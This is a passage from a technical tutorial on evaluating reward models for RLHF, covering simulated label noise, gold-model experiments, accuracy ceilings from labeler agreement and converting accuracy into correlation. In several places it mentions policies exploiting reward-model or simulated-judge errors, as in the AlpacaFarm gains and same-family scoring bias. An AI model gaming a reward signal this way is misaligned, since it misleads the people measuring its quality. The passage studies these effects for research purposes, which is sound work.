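Later researchers kept the five steps and changed the gold model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with 13 simulated annotators, made by prompting three OpenAI language models in different ways. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold model is a language model trained on readers' votes for stories. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has no gold model. For a policy trained on medical questions, it uses the result on a separate medical benchmark as the gold score. Gold models have also grown, reaching 70 billion parameters in *Revisiting scaling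 laws for reward optimization*.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, added several safeguards. They averaged the scores of two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. They then trained reward models from three families (Qwen, Llama and OLMo) on a shared pool of pairs, to which policies from all three families contributed equally. With 20,000 pairs each, the Qwen reward model reached 86.6% accuracy, against 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. Because any difference between families might then have come from accuracy alone, they also trained Qwen on only 3,000 pairs, which lowered its accuracy to 79.5%.

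### Choosing the noise

Noiseless labels are useful for studying the effects of dataset size or model size, because none of the reward model's errors come from wrong labels. They are also the least realistic choice, because even pairs with nearly equal true rewards are always labeled correctly.

A uniform flip reverses every label with the same probability. Dubois and colleagues reversed 25% of their simulated labels by replacing a random half of them with coin tosses, so they had to pay for only half the labels. With a single gold model, this noise is easy to reason about, because a perfect reward model agrees with 75% of the labels on average. Uniform flips are a good model of labelers who sometimes click carelessly but a poor one of labelers who struggle with close calls, because they make mistakes as common between a good answer and a dangerous one as between two nearly identical answers.

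Bradley–Terry sampling puts most of the mistakes on close pairs. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, control the amount of noise with a temperature, T:

P(A chosen over B) = σ((gold score of A − gold score of B) / T)

If labels for a pair are right 90% of the time at T = 1, the gap in gold score is log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, or about 2.2. Doubling the temperature halves the gap divided by T to 1.1, and σ(1.1) = 0.75. The odds of a correct label therefore fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 25%. The next table gives the chance of a correct label for four gaps.

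| Noise | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1.1 | Gap of 2.2 | Gap of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform 25% flip | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bradley–Terry, T = 1 | 55% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| Bradley–Terry, T = 2 | 52% | 63% | 75% | 90% |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the temperature T used to generate preference labels in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. Raising T from 1 to 1.1 did not affect their method's performance, but doubling it did. A pair labeled correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 is still labeled correctly 88% of the time at T = 1.1.

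The effect of temperature T on label noise depends on the scale of the gold scores. If the gaps in gold score between paired responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, T = 1 makes about a third of the labels wrong. If the standard deviation is 4, only 13% are wrong. Gold models differ in scale, so researchers should report the flip rate (the share of wrong labels) alongside T.

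Other simulated labelers have more specific failings. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for training simulated robots from preferences, compares six "teachers" that label pairs of short clips. One is perfect, one reverses 10% of its labels, and one follows Bradley–Terry probabilities. The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, multiplying each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the weight. The skipping teacher discards a pair if both clips have a low total reward. The sixth teacher marks a pair as a tie if the clips' total rewards are close.

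Wrong labels often led to poor policies, but skipping and ties did not. On a difficult four-legged walking task, both gave better results than perfect labels. One possible reason is that a perfect label on a near-tie pushes the two scores apart as if the difference mattered. Researchers should simulate skipping and ties if the real labeling interface offers them, because they change which comparisons reach the reward model. The myopic teacher is useful for testing the effect of errors that more labels won't average out. Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one failing to isolate its effect. They acknowledge that any single teacher may not match a real person.

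Even a teacher that never makes mistakes can be a poor model of people if it judges short clips by adding up the reward in each. Suppose a clip ends just before a robot reaches its goal. The robot has earned nothing yet, but a person would still prefer it to one that walked away. A 2022 study by Knox and others found that regret (how far behavior falls short of the best possible) predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Citing this result, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated labels for complete runs instead of clips.

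### Matching the noise to human disagreement

Simulated labelers should disagree with one another about as often as people do. Dubois and colleagues measured disagreement by comparing one label with the majority of three others for the same pair.

| Labelers | Disagreement with the majority of three others |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% |
| 13 simulated annotators | 26% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
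| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% |

If every pair is equally hard, we can calculate from these figures how much noise to add. If a labeler makes the more common choice with probability q, the majority of three labelers makes it with probability m = 3q² − 2q³. A single label then differs from the majority with probability q(1−m) + (1−q)m. For q = 0.80, this is 26%, so the simulated annotators behave like a gold model with a 20% flip rate. Flipping another 25% of the labels raises the flip rate to 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 35%. The formula then gives 43% disagreement, which matches the researchers' measurement. The crowdworkers' 35% disagreement corresponds to a flip rate of about 27%, so flipping 12% of the simulated labels would have matched the crowdworkers more closely than flipping 25%.

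The average disagreement rate doesn't show which pairs people disagree about. Labelers who choose at random on half the pairs, and make the more common choice 85% of the time on the rest, also disagree with the majority about 35% of the time. To see where disagreement occurs, a researcher can collect several human labels per pair, sort the pairs by their gap in gold score, and compare human and simulated disagreement at each size of gap. Bradley–Terry sampling with a fitted temperature is the better match if people disagree mostly on close pairs, while flipping labels at a uniform rate is better if their disagreement doesn't depend on the gap.

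Too little label noise can change an experiment's conclusion. Dubois and colleagues found that, with crowdworkers' labels, stronger optimization eventually made the policies worse. The noisy simulated labels reproduced this decline, but labels from the single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though they agreed well with human majorities. Most of the difference came from flipping some of the simulated labels.

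### How the design can mislead

A reward model may share mistakes with a gold model from the same family. If both overrate bulleted lists, the shared mistake counts as recovered reward. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models throughout, and they warned that correlation between reward models might keep their results from applying to real settings. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* likewise uses Qwen3 models for the reward models and the policies. A reward model with this problem is less accurate when people or an unrelated model judge the same pairs.

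Wang and colleagues made such a check on 444 pairs. Their two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4% of the pairs, while two judges from the unrelated Gemma family agreed with the averaged gold score on 85.4% and 86.4%. The difference may reflect errors that the gold models share, since both belong to the same series, or the judges' own mistakes. Elsewhere in the experiment, reward models rated responses from their own family's policy at least 0.1 standard deviations higher, relative to the gold score, than other reward models did. Both gold models were also related to some of the reward models. OLMo's reward model was related to neither gold model but was nearly as accurate as Llama's, which suggests that Llama's gained little from being related to one.

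Reusing labels between training and testing can also inflate accuracy. Suppose 25% of labels are wrong and a tenth of the test pairs, with their labels, also appeared in training. A reward model that memorized those labels agrees with all of them, including the wrong ones. If it orders every other pair correctly, its label accuracy is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 100% = 77.5%, above the 75% ceiling that a perfect reward model would reach. A label accuracy above the ceiling therefore indicates a leak, but a weaker reward model could have the same leak without exceeding it. Testing on new prompts against the noiseless gold order avoids the problem.

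Simulated labeling errors are usually random, but people often make the same mistakes. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* For each pair of clips of a simulated walking robot, they took the majority choice of 50 people, which removes most random errors. They compared policies trained on these choices with policies trained on perfect labels from the task's reward formula. Both sets performed about equally well until the last of ten rounds of labeling, after which the policies trained on human labels fell behind. The table gives the performance of both sets from then on, as a share of that of a policy trained directly on the formula.

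| Task | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 61% | 96% |
| Walk | 80% | 91% |
| Run | 53% | 60% |

The policy that people had trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once. Training only on pairs with strong agreement did not meaningfully help, which also suggests that random disagreement was not the main problem. But when the researchers compared human and simulated labels on the same pairs from the first round, human labels produced better policies on all three tasks, with 87% against 69% for walking. "Perfect" simulated labels are therefore not an upper limit on what a policy can learn from people.

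The gold score can also be wrong, because a gold model is usually a trained reward model with errors, and optimization can find responses that it overrates. In *AlpacaFarm*, PPO training on noisy simulated labels raised the policy's win rate against a reference model from 37% to 47%, according to simulated judges. Human judges gave the best such policy a win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for the policy before PPO. The ten-point gain may have come from exploiting the simulated judges' errors or from differences between simulated and human preferences.

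Researchers can look for such weaknesses before they start an experiment. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the shorter response won 55.6% of the gold-labeled pairs, which makes a simple bias toward length unlikely. Their gold score was also 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for responses that repeated a user's wrong answer than for those that didn't.

### What the results imply about people

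Gold-model experiments are better at showing which method works best than at predicting how well it will work. Dubois and colleagues ranked eleven models in simulation and again with human judges, training their own methods on human labels for the second ranking. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 for only the models they trained themselves. The settings and the size of the gains transferred less well. They chose a KL penalty of β = 0.02 for PPO with human labels but 0.002 with simulated ones. PPO trained on human labels reached a human win rate of 55%, 12 points higher than PPO trained on noisy simulated labels.

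If a reward model recovers 85% of a gold model's order from 40,000 noisy labels, that result applies to people only if their errors resemble the simulated ones and their standard is as easy to learn as the gold model's. A gold model is a neural network much like the reward model that imitates it, so a large enough reward model could reproduce its scores almost exactly. But human judgment may depend on facts that neither network can check. Gao and colleagues add that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want.

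A researcher can use simulation to narrow down the methods, then confirm the best ones with a smaller number of human labels. Metcalf and colleagues found the clearest divergence late in training, when the policy's behavior was close to the target and people found it hard to choose, so that check especially needs human labels for responses that are hard to tell apart.

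## Finding the highest accuracy that noisy test labels allow

A developer who tests a reward model on human labels has no gold model to check it against. To judge whether 70% accuracy on those labels is good, the developer first has to find the highest accuracy that the noise in the labels allows.

### From labelers' choices to a ceiling

Let p be the chance that a labeler, picked at random, prefers the first of two responses. A predictor that chooses the first response matches the label with probability p, and one that chooses the second matches it with probability 1 − p. The best predictor chooses whichever response most labelers prefer. Its average score over all the test pairs is the ceiling:

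accuracy ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

If a test set has three pairs with p equal to 0.50, 0.25 and 1.00, the best predictor matches 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels, so the ceiling is 75%. Statisticians call the remaining 25% the Bayes error. The formula doesn't involve a reward model, so a developer can estimate the ceiling from labels alone before training one.

The formula treats the response most labelers prefer as the better one. The calculations below do the same, until the discussion of biases that labelers share.

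### What agreement between two labelers implies

Nobody observes p directly, but a developer can collect two labels per pair and count how often they match. Two independent labelers agree on a pair with probability p² + (1−p)². This is easier to compare with the ceiling after a change of variable. Let the lead, d, be the share of labelers who prefer the more popular response minus the share who prefer the other. A 75–25 split has a lead of 0.5. For each pair,

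best possible accuracy = (1 + d)/2

chance that two labelers agree = (1 + d²)/2

The lead is between 0 and 1, so d² is never larger than d, and the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate, a. The average of d² is also at least the square of the average of d, so the average lead is at most √(2a − 1). Together these give

a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

Suppose two labelers agree on 73% of pairs. The ceiling then depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

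| Pattern of disagreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 46% of pairs are clear and 54% are coin flips | 73% |
| Normally distributed noise | 80% |
| Constant flip rate of 16% | 84% |

In the middle row, the reward gaps in the test set follow a normal distribution, and each labeler adds a normally distributed error to the gap. Bradley–Terry noise gives nearly the same result.

The highest achievable accuracy is therefore at least as high as the agreement between people. Two labelers can disagree because either one made a random error, while a reward model that has learned the majority's preference adds no random error of its own. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this by simulating two labelers who chose between two classes with logistic probabilities. The labelers scored 0.58 against each other on F1, a measure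 that balances false alarms against missed cases. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels scored 0.67 against them. The paper also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems that scored above human agreement. In further simulations, the model could score below human agreement when it lacked information that the labelers used.

### Agreement and accuracy in human data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers also divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, leaving out a different group each time. The models were 72.4% accurate for labelers they had trained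 on and 69.6% accurate for the group left out, so some of their accuracy probably came from learning the habits of particular people.

OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts allows the same comparison for three sets of summaries. The reward model there had 6.7 billion parameters.

| Responses compared | Two labelers agree | Possible ceiling | Reward model agrees with labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
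| InstructGPT data | 72.6% | 73–84% | 72.4% |
| Summaries, 1.3-billion-parameter policy | 68.6% | 69–80% | 70.8% |
| Summaries, 6.7-billion-parameter policy | 70.8% | 71–82% | 69.7% |
| Summaries, 6.7-billion-parameter policy after RLHF | 60.4% | 60–73% | 62.3% |

In every row, the reward model agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other. The noisy labels may allow accuracy about ten percentage points higher, so this agreement does not show that the model had learned all it could.

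The ceiling also depends on the responses being compared. Labelers agreed on only about 60% of pairs from the policy after RLHF (standard error 5.9 points), probably because the summaries had become more alike. The reward model's score on these pairs was 7 points lower than on pairs from a policy of the same size before RLHF, and a lower ceiling could account for much of that difference.

The researchers on the summarization project labeled some pairs themselves and agreed with one another 73% of the time. The majority choice of three or more hired labelers matched a researcher's choice 84% of the time. A predictor can thus score 11 points above the agreement rate, about as high as the upper bound allows, although both percentages have standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

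Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from the same data that show how much p can vary. Twenty-two people compared each pair of summaries, splitting 11–11 on one pair and voting unanimously on the other. Labelers agreed 72% of the time overall. If the flip rate were constant, that agreement would imply a rate of 17%, and an 11–11 split would occur about once in 3,600 pairs. The examples were chosen for contrast, but they suggest that some pairs are close to coin flips and that the ceiling is therefore below its upper bound.

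Agreement was lower in the data Anthropic collected for its assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. This is still a lower bound on the highest accuracy possible on the crowdworkers' labels, because a model that made the same choices as the researchers would reach it. The upper bound of 75% applies only if both groups have the same preferences. On a sample of about 320 pairs, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

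Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. This rule probably removes many near-ties and raises the highest accuracy the labels allow, so a reward model's accuracy on the remaining pairs will tend to overstate its accuracy on all pairs.

### How ties change the agreement rate

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two people relabel each of 720 pairs from Anthropic's data and let them answer "no preference". The two answers were identical for 59% of pairs. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer.

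Neither figure fits the formulas above, which assume that everyone picks a response, but the published shares let us calculate figures that do. The labelers picked opposite responses for 19% of pairs, and exactly one of them had no preference for 22%. Since 20% of all answers were "no preference", both labelers must have had no preference for about 9% of pairs. They therefore picked the same response for the remaining 50%.

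- If the developer drops every pair with a "no preference" answer, agreement is 50/(50 + 19), or about 72%.
- If people without a preference have to choose and do so at random, agreement is about 66%.

The developer should use whichever figure matches how the test set treats ties. Newer datasets differ on this, so their agreement rates are hard to compare. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of generated images, and any two of them agreed 83.8% of the time when both picked an image. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) counted ties as a separate answer in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses, and found that two experts gave different answers in 50.1% of the comparisons.

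Automatic judges often match the level of agreement between people in these newer datasets too. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels for each pair of responses to instructions. People scored 67.0% when each was compared with the others, and the best automatic judge scored 67.4%. As with the reward models above, the judge may still be well below the highest accuracy that the labels allow.

### Correcting a measured accuracy

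With a constant flip rate, the reward model matches a label in two ways. Either both are right, or both are wrong:

label accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − flip rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × flip rate

Solving for true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (label accuracy − flip rate)/(1 − 2 × flip rate)

If a reward model agrees with 70% of the test labels and 25% of the labels are flipped, its true accuracy is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.50 = 90%. The formula assumes that the model is no more likely to be wrong on mislabeled pairs than on correctly labeled ones.

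That assumption usually fails when labelers make most of their mistakes on close pairs, because the reward model tends to make mistakes on the same pairs. For normally distributed noise, the correction is

sin(180° × (true accuracy − ½)) = sin(180° × (label accuracy − ½)) / sin(180° × (ceiling − ½))

which follows from the arcsine relation between accuracy and correlation derived in the next section. With the same ceiling of 75% and label accuracy of 70%, the right-hand side is sin 36°/sin 45° = 0.83. The angle with that sine is 56.2°, so true accuracy is ½ + 56.2/180, or about 81%.

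The two answers differ by nine points because some mistakes cost more label accuracy than others. If the model picks the less popular response on a pair that splits labelers 75–25, it matches 25% of labels instead of 75% and loses 50 points on that pair, which is the lead. On a pair that splits them 51–49, it loses only 2 points. Over the whole test set,

ceiling − label accuracy = share of pairs the model gets wrong × average lead on those pairs

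A shortfall of 5 points can therefore come from a few mistakes on clear pairs or many mistakes on close ones. In the last row of this table, the model is right on 90% of the clear pairs and performs at chance on the close ones.

| Noise, with a ceiling of 75% | Two labelers agree | Average lead on the model's mistakes | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flip rate | 62.5% | 50 points | 90% |
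| Normally distributed | 66.7% | 27 points | 81% |
| Half clear pairs, half near coin flips | 75% | 17 points | 70% |

InstructGPT's reward models would have a true accuracy of 83%, 80% or 72%, depending on which of the three kinds of noise the labels contain. These figures assume that the agreement rate of 72.6% applies to the pairs used to test the reward models. The 80% figure is the most plausible, since people find close pairs harder to judge, but a developer should report the range unless repeated labels show which kind of noise is present.

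### Error bars before and after correction

With 2,000 independent test pairs, a label accuracy of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000), or 1.0 percentage point. The 95% interval is 68% to 72%.

The constant-flip correction divides by 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which doubles the standard error of the measured accuracy. The corrected accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval of 86% to 94%. If the noise is normally distributed instead, the corrected accuracy is 81%, with a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval of 77% to 86%.

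These intervals don't account for error in the developer's estimate of the flip rate. The corrected accuracy would be 83% if the flip rate were 20% instead of 25%, and 100% if the flip rate were 30%. Suppose the developer collects two labels on each of 500 other pairs, and the two labels agree on 62.5% of the pairs. The estimated flip rate is then 25%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. This raises the standard error of the corrected accuracy from 2.0 to 4.0 points and widens the interval to 82% to 98%. Another thousand double-labeled pairs would narrow the interval more than another thousand test pairs.

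Correcting measured accuracy for label noise doesn't help a developer choose between two reward models tested on the same labels. If every label has a 25% chance of being flipped, the correction doubles both the difference between the models' accuracies and the standard error of that difference.

### Estimating the noise from repeated labels

Two labels per pair are enough to calculate the agreement rate and its bounds. With more labels, the developer can try to estimate the ceiling itself, but averaging the share of votes that went to the more popular response gives too high an estimate, because chance alone makes one response look more popular. If five labelers choose by coin toss, the more popular response gets 69% of the votes on average, although the ceiling is 50%.

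In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used this method on comparisons of AI-generated graphic designs. Five professional designers judged each pair, and they split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. On average, 74.1% of the designers sided with the majority, and the paper treats this figure as the accuracy of a single designer and a natural upper bound. But two designers agree on all 5–0 pairs, 60% of the time on 4–1 pairs and 40% of the time on 3–2 pairs, or 57.6% overall. By the formula above, the ceiling for predicting a new designer's choice is at most 69.5%.

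The developer can avoid this bias by splitting the labelers into two groups and using the majority label from one group to predict single labels from the other. This estimate is too low, because a small group's majority is sometimes wrong about what most people prefer. The true ceiling lies between the two estimates, as this table shows for a constant flip rate of 20%, where the ceiling is 80%. The third column gives the accuracy of predicting each label from the others, with ties broken at random.

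| Labels per pair | Average share for the larger side | Majority of the others predicts a label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 81.4% | 73.8% |
| 11 | 80.1% | 78.8% |

With three labels, the gap between the two estimates is 16 points. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, found a similar problem in a dataset of emotions in text with about 3.4 labelers per item. Depending on the method, estimates of the lowest possible error for a seven-way classification ranged from 20% to 39%. The classifier's error was 39%, so it could have been at its limit, or about half its errors could have been avoidable.

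Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) prove a general upper limit on the bias of the larger-side method in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* With 1,000 pairs and five labels each, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. The actual bias is much smaller, but the developer can't calculate it from the theorem. The same paper proves that the bias disappears if the developer knows from another source which response most people prefer. One label per pair is then enough, because the ceiling is the share of labels that match the known majority.

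Developers don't always need to collect new labels for this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists public datasets with several labels per comparison, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Jha found two of four datasets unsuitable for comparing groups of labelers, one because no two people rated the same item and the other because its release left out who gave each rating.

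### Separating careless labels from different preferences

Labelers may disagree because they choose inconsistently or because they consistently want different things. To distinguish these causes, *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends having the same people label some items twice, as well as asking different people. If labelers repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with others only 73% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. A reward model that takes the person's identity as an input could then exceed the accuracy ceiling for one that doesn't. In the small study of repeated comparisons described earlier, people matched their own choices only 68.0% of the time, so inconsistency alone could produce agreement rates like those in the table of OpenAI data.

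The developer can use a similar comparison to check whether two groups, such as crowdworkers and experts, have the same preferences. If p is the chance that a crowdworker prefers the first response and q is the chance that an expert does, then

average agreement within the groups − agreement between the groups = average of (p − q)²

Suppose that two crowdworkers agree 73% of the time, two experts also agree 73% of the time, and a crowdworker agrees with an expert 68% of the time. If the two groups had the same preferences, all three rates would be equal. These rates imply that the average squared difference between the fraction of crowdworkers and the fraction of experts who prefer a given response is 0.05, so the two fractions typically differ by about 22 percentage points on a pair.

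Expert relabeling gives a more direct estimate of the flip rate, provided that the experts judge by the standard the developer cares about. Experts also make mistakes, and a simple comparison would count those as labelers' errors. If experts are wrong on a share e of pairs, independently of the labelers, then

flip rate = (disagreement with experts − e)/(1 − 2e)

If experts disagree with 30% of the test labels and are themselves wrong 10% of the time, the flip rate is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. Discussion may reduce experts' errors. Gooding and Mansoor note that researchers on the summarization project agreed on 65% to 80% of pairs when they judged alone and about 95% when they discussed them. But some of that increase may come from people deferring to colleagues, so a developer should record each expert's choice before any discussion.

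### When labelers share a bias

Repeated labels measure how often people disagree with the majority. If the majority is wrong, the correction gives the share of pairs on which the reward model agrees with the majority, not its true accuracy. For the labelers who favored length in the earlier example, the constant-flip formula would give a corrected accuracy of 100% for the biased reward model, whose true accuracy was 75%, and only 86% for the perfect one.

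If the majority prefers the worse response on a share b of pairs, the corrected accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most b. With b = 10%, a corrected accuracy of 90% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%. A reward model trained on the same people's labels is likely to be near the bottom of that range because it learns their mistakes, and if it copies all of them, its true accuracy is 80%.

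Bai and colleagues observed one such mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses that included web links, even when the links didn't work. Asking a few experts to follow the links would have exposed the mistake.

Disagreement between groups of labelers can be a warning of shared bias, but chance can produce some of it. Jha selected 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and the experts picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these. But if every labeler in both groups had the same flip rate of 17%, the groups would still pick opposite winners on about 8% of such pairs. With two labels per group, a developer can't tell from this figure alone how much of the conflict is bias.

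Jha also found that three automatic judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. The cause is unclear, but the difference means that a judge's measured accuracy can depend on who labeled the test set.

### Scores above the ceiling

Suppose a reward model matches 78% of 2,000 test labels and the estimated flip rate is 25%. The correction gives (0.78 − 0.25)/0.50 = 106%, which is impossible. The score is also about three standard errors above the 75% ceiling, so a lucky choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain it. Inoshita treats such a result as a sign of error and lists three possible causes: an underestimated ceiling, test labels that leaked into training, and a ceiling calculated for a different kind of test.

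If a reward model scores above the estimated ceiling, the least worrying explanation is that the estimate was too low. This is also the most likely explanation if the developer used human agreement as the ceiling, because a reward model can legitimately score higher than people do. On a set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues' reward model scored 86%, while people averaged 75%.

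The accuracy ceiling depends on the type of label, because majority votes are easier to predict than single choices. In the graphic design data, the ceiling for single labels is at most 69.5%. If every pair had the corresponding flip rate of 30.5%, a perfect predictor would match 83% of five-person majorities. Zhu and colleagues suggest treating any accuracy above 78% as suspect, but that threshold is too high for single labels and may be too low for majority votes.

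A reward model can also exceed a correctly estimated ceiling by learning the habits of the people who labeled the test set. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes a medical example. Specialists typically agree on whether a brain recording is normal for 82% to 88% of recordings, but models exceeded that range on a dataset that a single team had labeled. The models had learned to reproduce that team's judgment, which other specialists would not necessarily have shared.

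To find out which explanation applies, the developer can remove test prompts that resemble training prompts, then collect new labels from people who did not contribute to the training data. If removing the similar prompts lowers the score, labels had leaked. If the score falls only with the new labels, and the new labelers agree with one another as often as the old ones did, the reward model had learned the old labelers' habits.

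## Converting accuracy into the share of true reward recovered

Guessing alone gives 50% accuracy, so a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% hasn't recovered 80% of the true reward. Recovery is easier to express with ρ, the correlation between the model's scores and the true rewards of responses to the same prompt. Its square, ρ², is the share of the variation in true reward that the scores explain.

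### From accuracy to correlation

Take two random responses to the same prompt. Let x be the difference in their true rewards and y the difference in their scores, each divided by its standard deviation. If x and y are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where e is a normally distributed error that is independent of x. Now plot x against e. The cloud of points is round, so a pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. The true order of the two responses flips at the line x = 0, and the reward model's order flips at the line y = 0. These lines cross at the center, at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The model is wrong about the pairs in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which make up a share arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. Therefore

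true accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

and, in the other direction, ρ = sin(180° × (true accuracy − ½)).

| True accuracy | ρ | ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Going from 50% to 60% accuracy adds only 0.10 to ρ², while going from 70% to 80% adds 0.31.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, give the same relation in another form. They treat the reward model's score as the true reward, with standard deviation σ_r, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Their formula is

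true accuracy = 1 − ∫₀^∞ (1/(σ_r√π)) × e^(−x²/(4σ_r²)) × Φ(−x/(√2σ)) dx

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper describes this as too complex to solve analytically and solves it numerically, but it does have a closed form. Write k for σ_r/σ. The slope of the accuracy with respect to k is 1/(π(1 + k²)), and the accuracy is ½ when k = 0, so

true accuracy = ½ + arctan(k)/π

In this model ρ² = σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²), so the angle whose tangent is k has sine ρ, and the two formulas agree. For example, when the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the integral is ¼, so the accuracy is 75% and ρ² is 0.50, as in the table.

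A developer who has only noisy labels must first correct the accuracy for noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the correlation between the scores and a labeler's noisy judgments is ρ times the correlation between those judgments and the true reward, so the correction in the previous section divides one sine by another. For a label accuracy of 70% and a ceiling of 75%, the correction gives ρ = 0.83 and ρ² = 0.69. Converting the uncorrected 70% would give a ρ² of only 0.35. With 2,000 test pairs, the 95% interval for the corrected ρ² runs from about 0.57 to 0.81, even if the developer knows the ceiling exactly.

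### When the conversion fails

The formula can be badly wrong if a few responses are much worse than the rest. Suppose 5% of responses contain a dangerous error that lowers the true reward by 10, while ordinary differences in quality have a standard deviation of 1. The next table compares two reward models.

| What the reward model detects | True accuracy | ρ² from the formula | Actual ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
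| Only ordinary quality | 95% | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Only dangerous errors | 55% | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Dangerous errors cause most of the variation in reward, but they determine which response is preferred in fewer than one pair in ten, so the model that misses them scores higher on accuracy.

The conversion also assumes that the reward model's errors are equally large for every kind of response. Suppose a model reproduces the true reward exactly on laundry questions but scores answers to tax questions at random, with the same spread. If half the prompts are of each kind, its accuracy is 75%. The formula gives ρ = 0.71, but the correlation over all the prompts is 0.50. Uneven label noise can produce a model like this. Pan and colleagues show that the expected training loss for a response is a weighted average of the loss against its true label and the loss against wrong labels, where the weight on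 the wrong labels is the error rate for that response. The reward model therefore learns more errors on the kinds of response that labelers often misjudge.

The choice of test pairs affects the estimate just as much. A reward model with ρ² = 0.50 gets 75% of random pairs right. If the developer tests it only on the half of the pairs with the widest gaps in true reward, its accuracy is 87.5%, which the formula converts to a ρ² of 0.85. On the other half, its accuracy is 62.5%, which converts to 0.15. Dropping comparisons in which labelers had only a weak preference, as Anthropic did, probably raises the estimate. The developer should apply the formula only to pairs drawn at random from the policy of interest.

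### Rank correlation

A developer who has several responses to each prompt can compare whole rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, it equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it adds no information beyond accuracy on the same pairs. Spearman's correlation uses the squared difference between each response's two ranks, so it penalizes one large misplacement more than several small ones.

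Pairwise accuracy and rank correlation don't show whether a reward model's mistakes are near the top of the ranking. Suppose five responses have true rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. One reward model moves the third-best response to first place, and another moves the worst response up to third place. Both order eight of the ten pairs correctly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.6 and a Spearman correlation of 0.7. But best-of-5 sampling returns the third-best response with the first model and the best response with the second.

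Wen and colleagues include a measure that separates these models. It is the true reward of the model's top-ranked response minus the average true reward of the five responses, divided by the true reward of the best response minus that same average. The first model scores (2 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0 and the second scores 1. This measure requires numerical true rewards, whereas rank correlation requires only the true order.

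### Excess log loss and calibration

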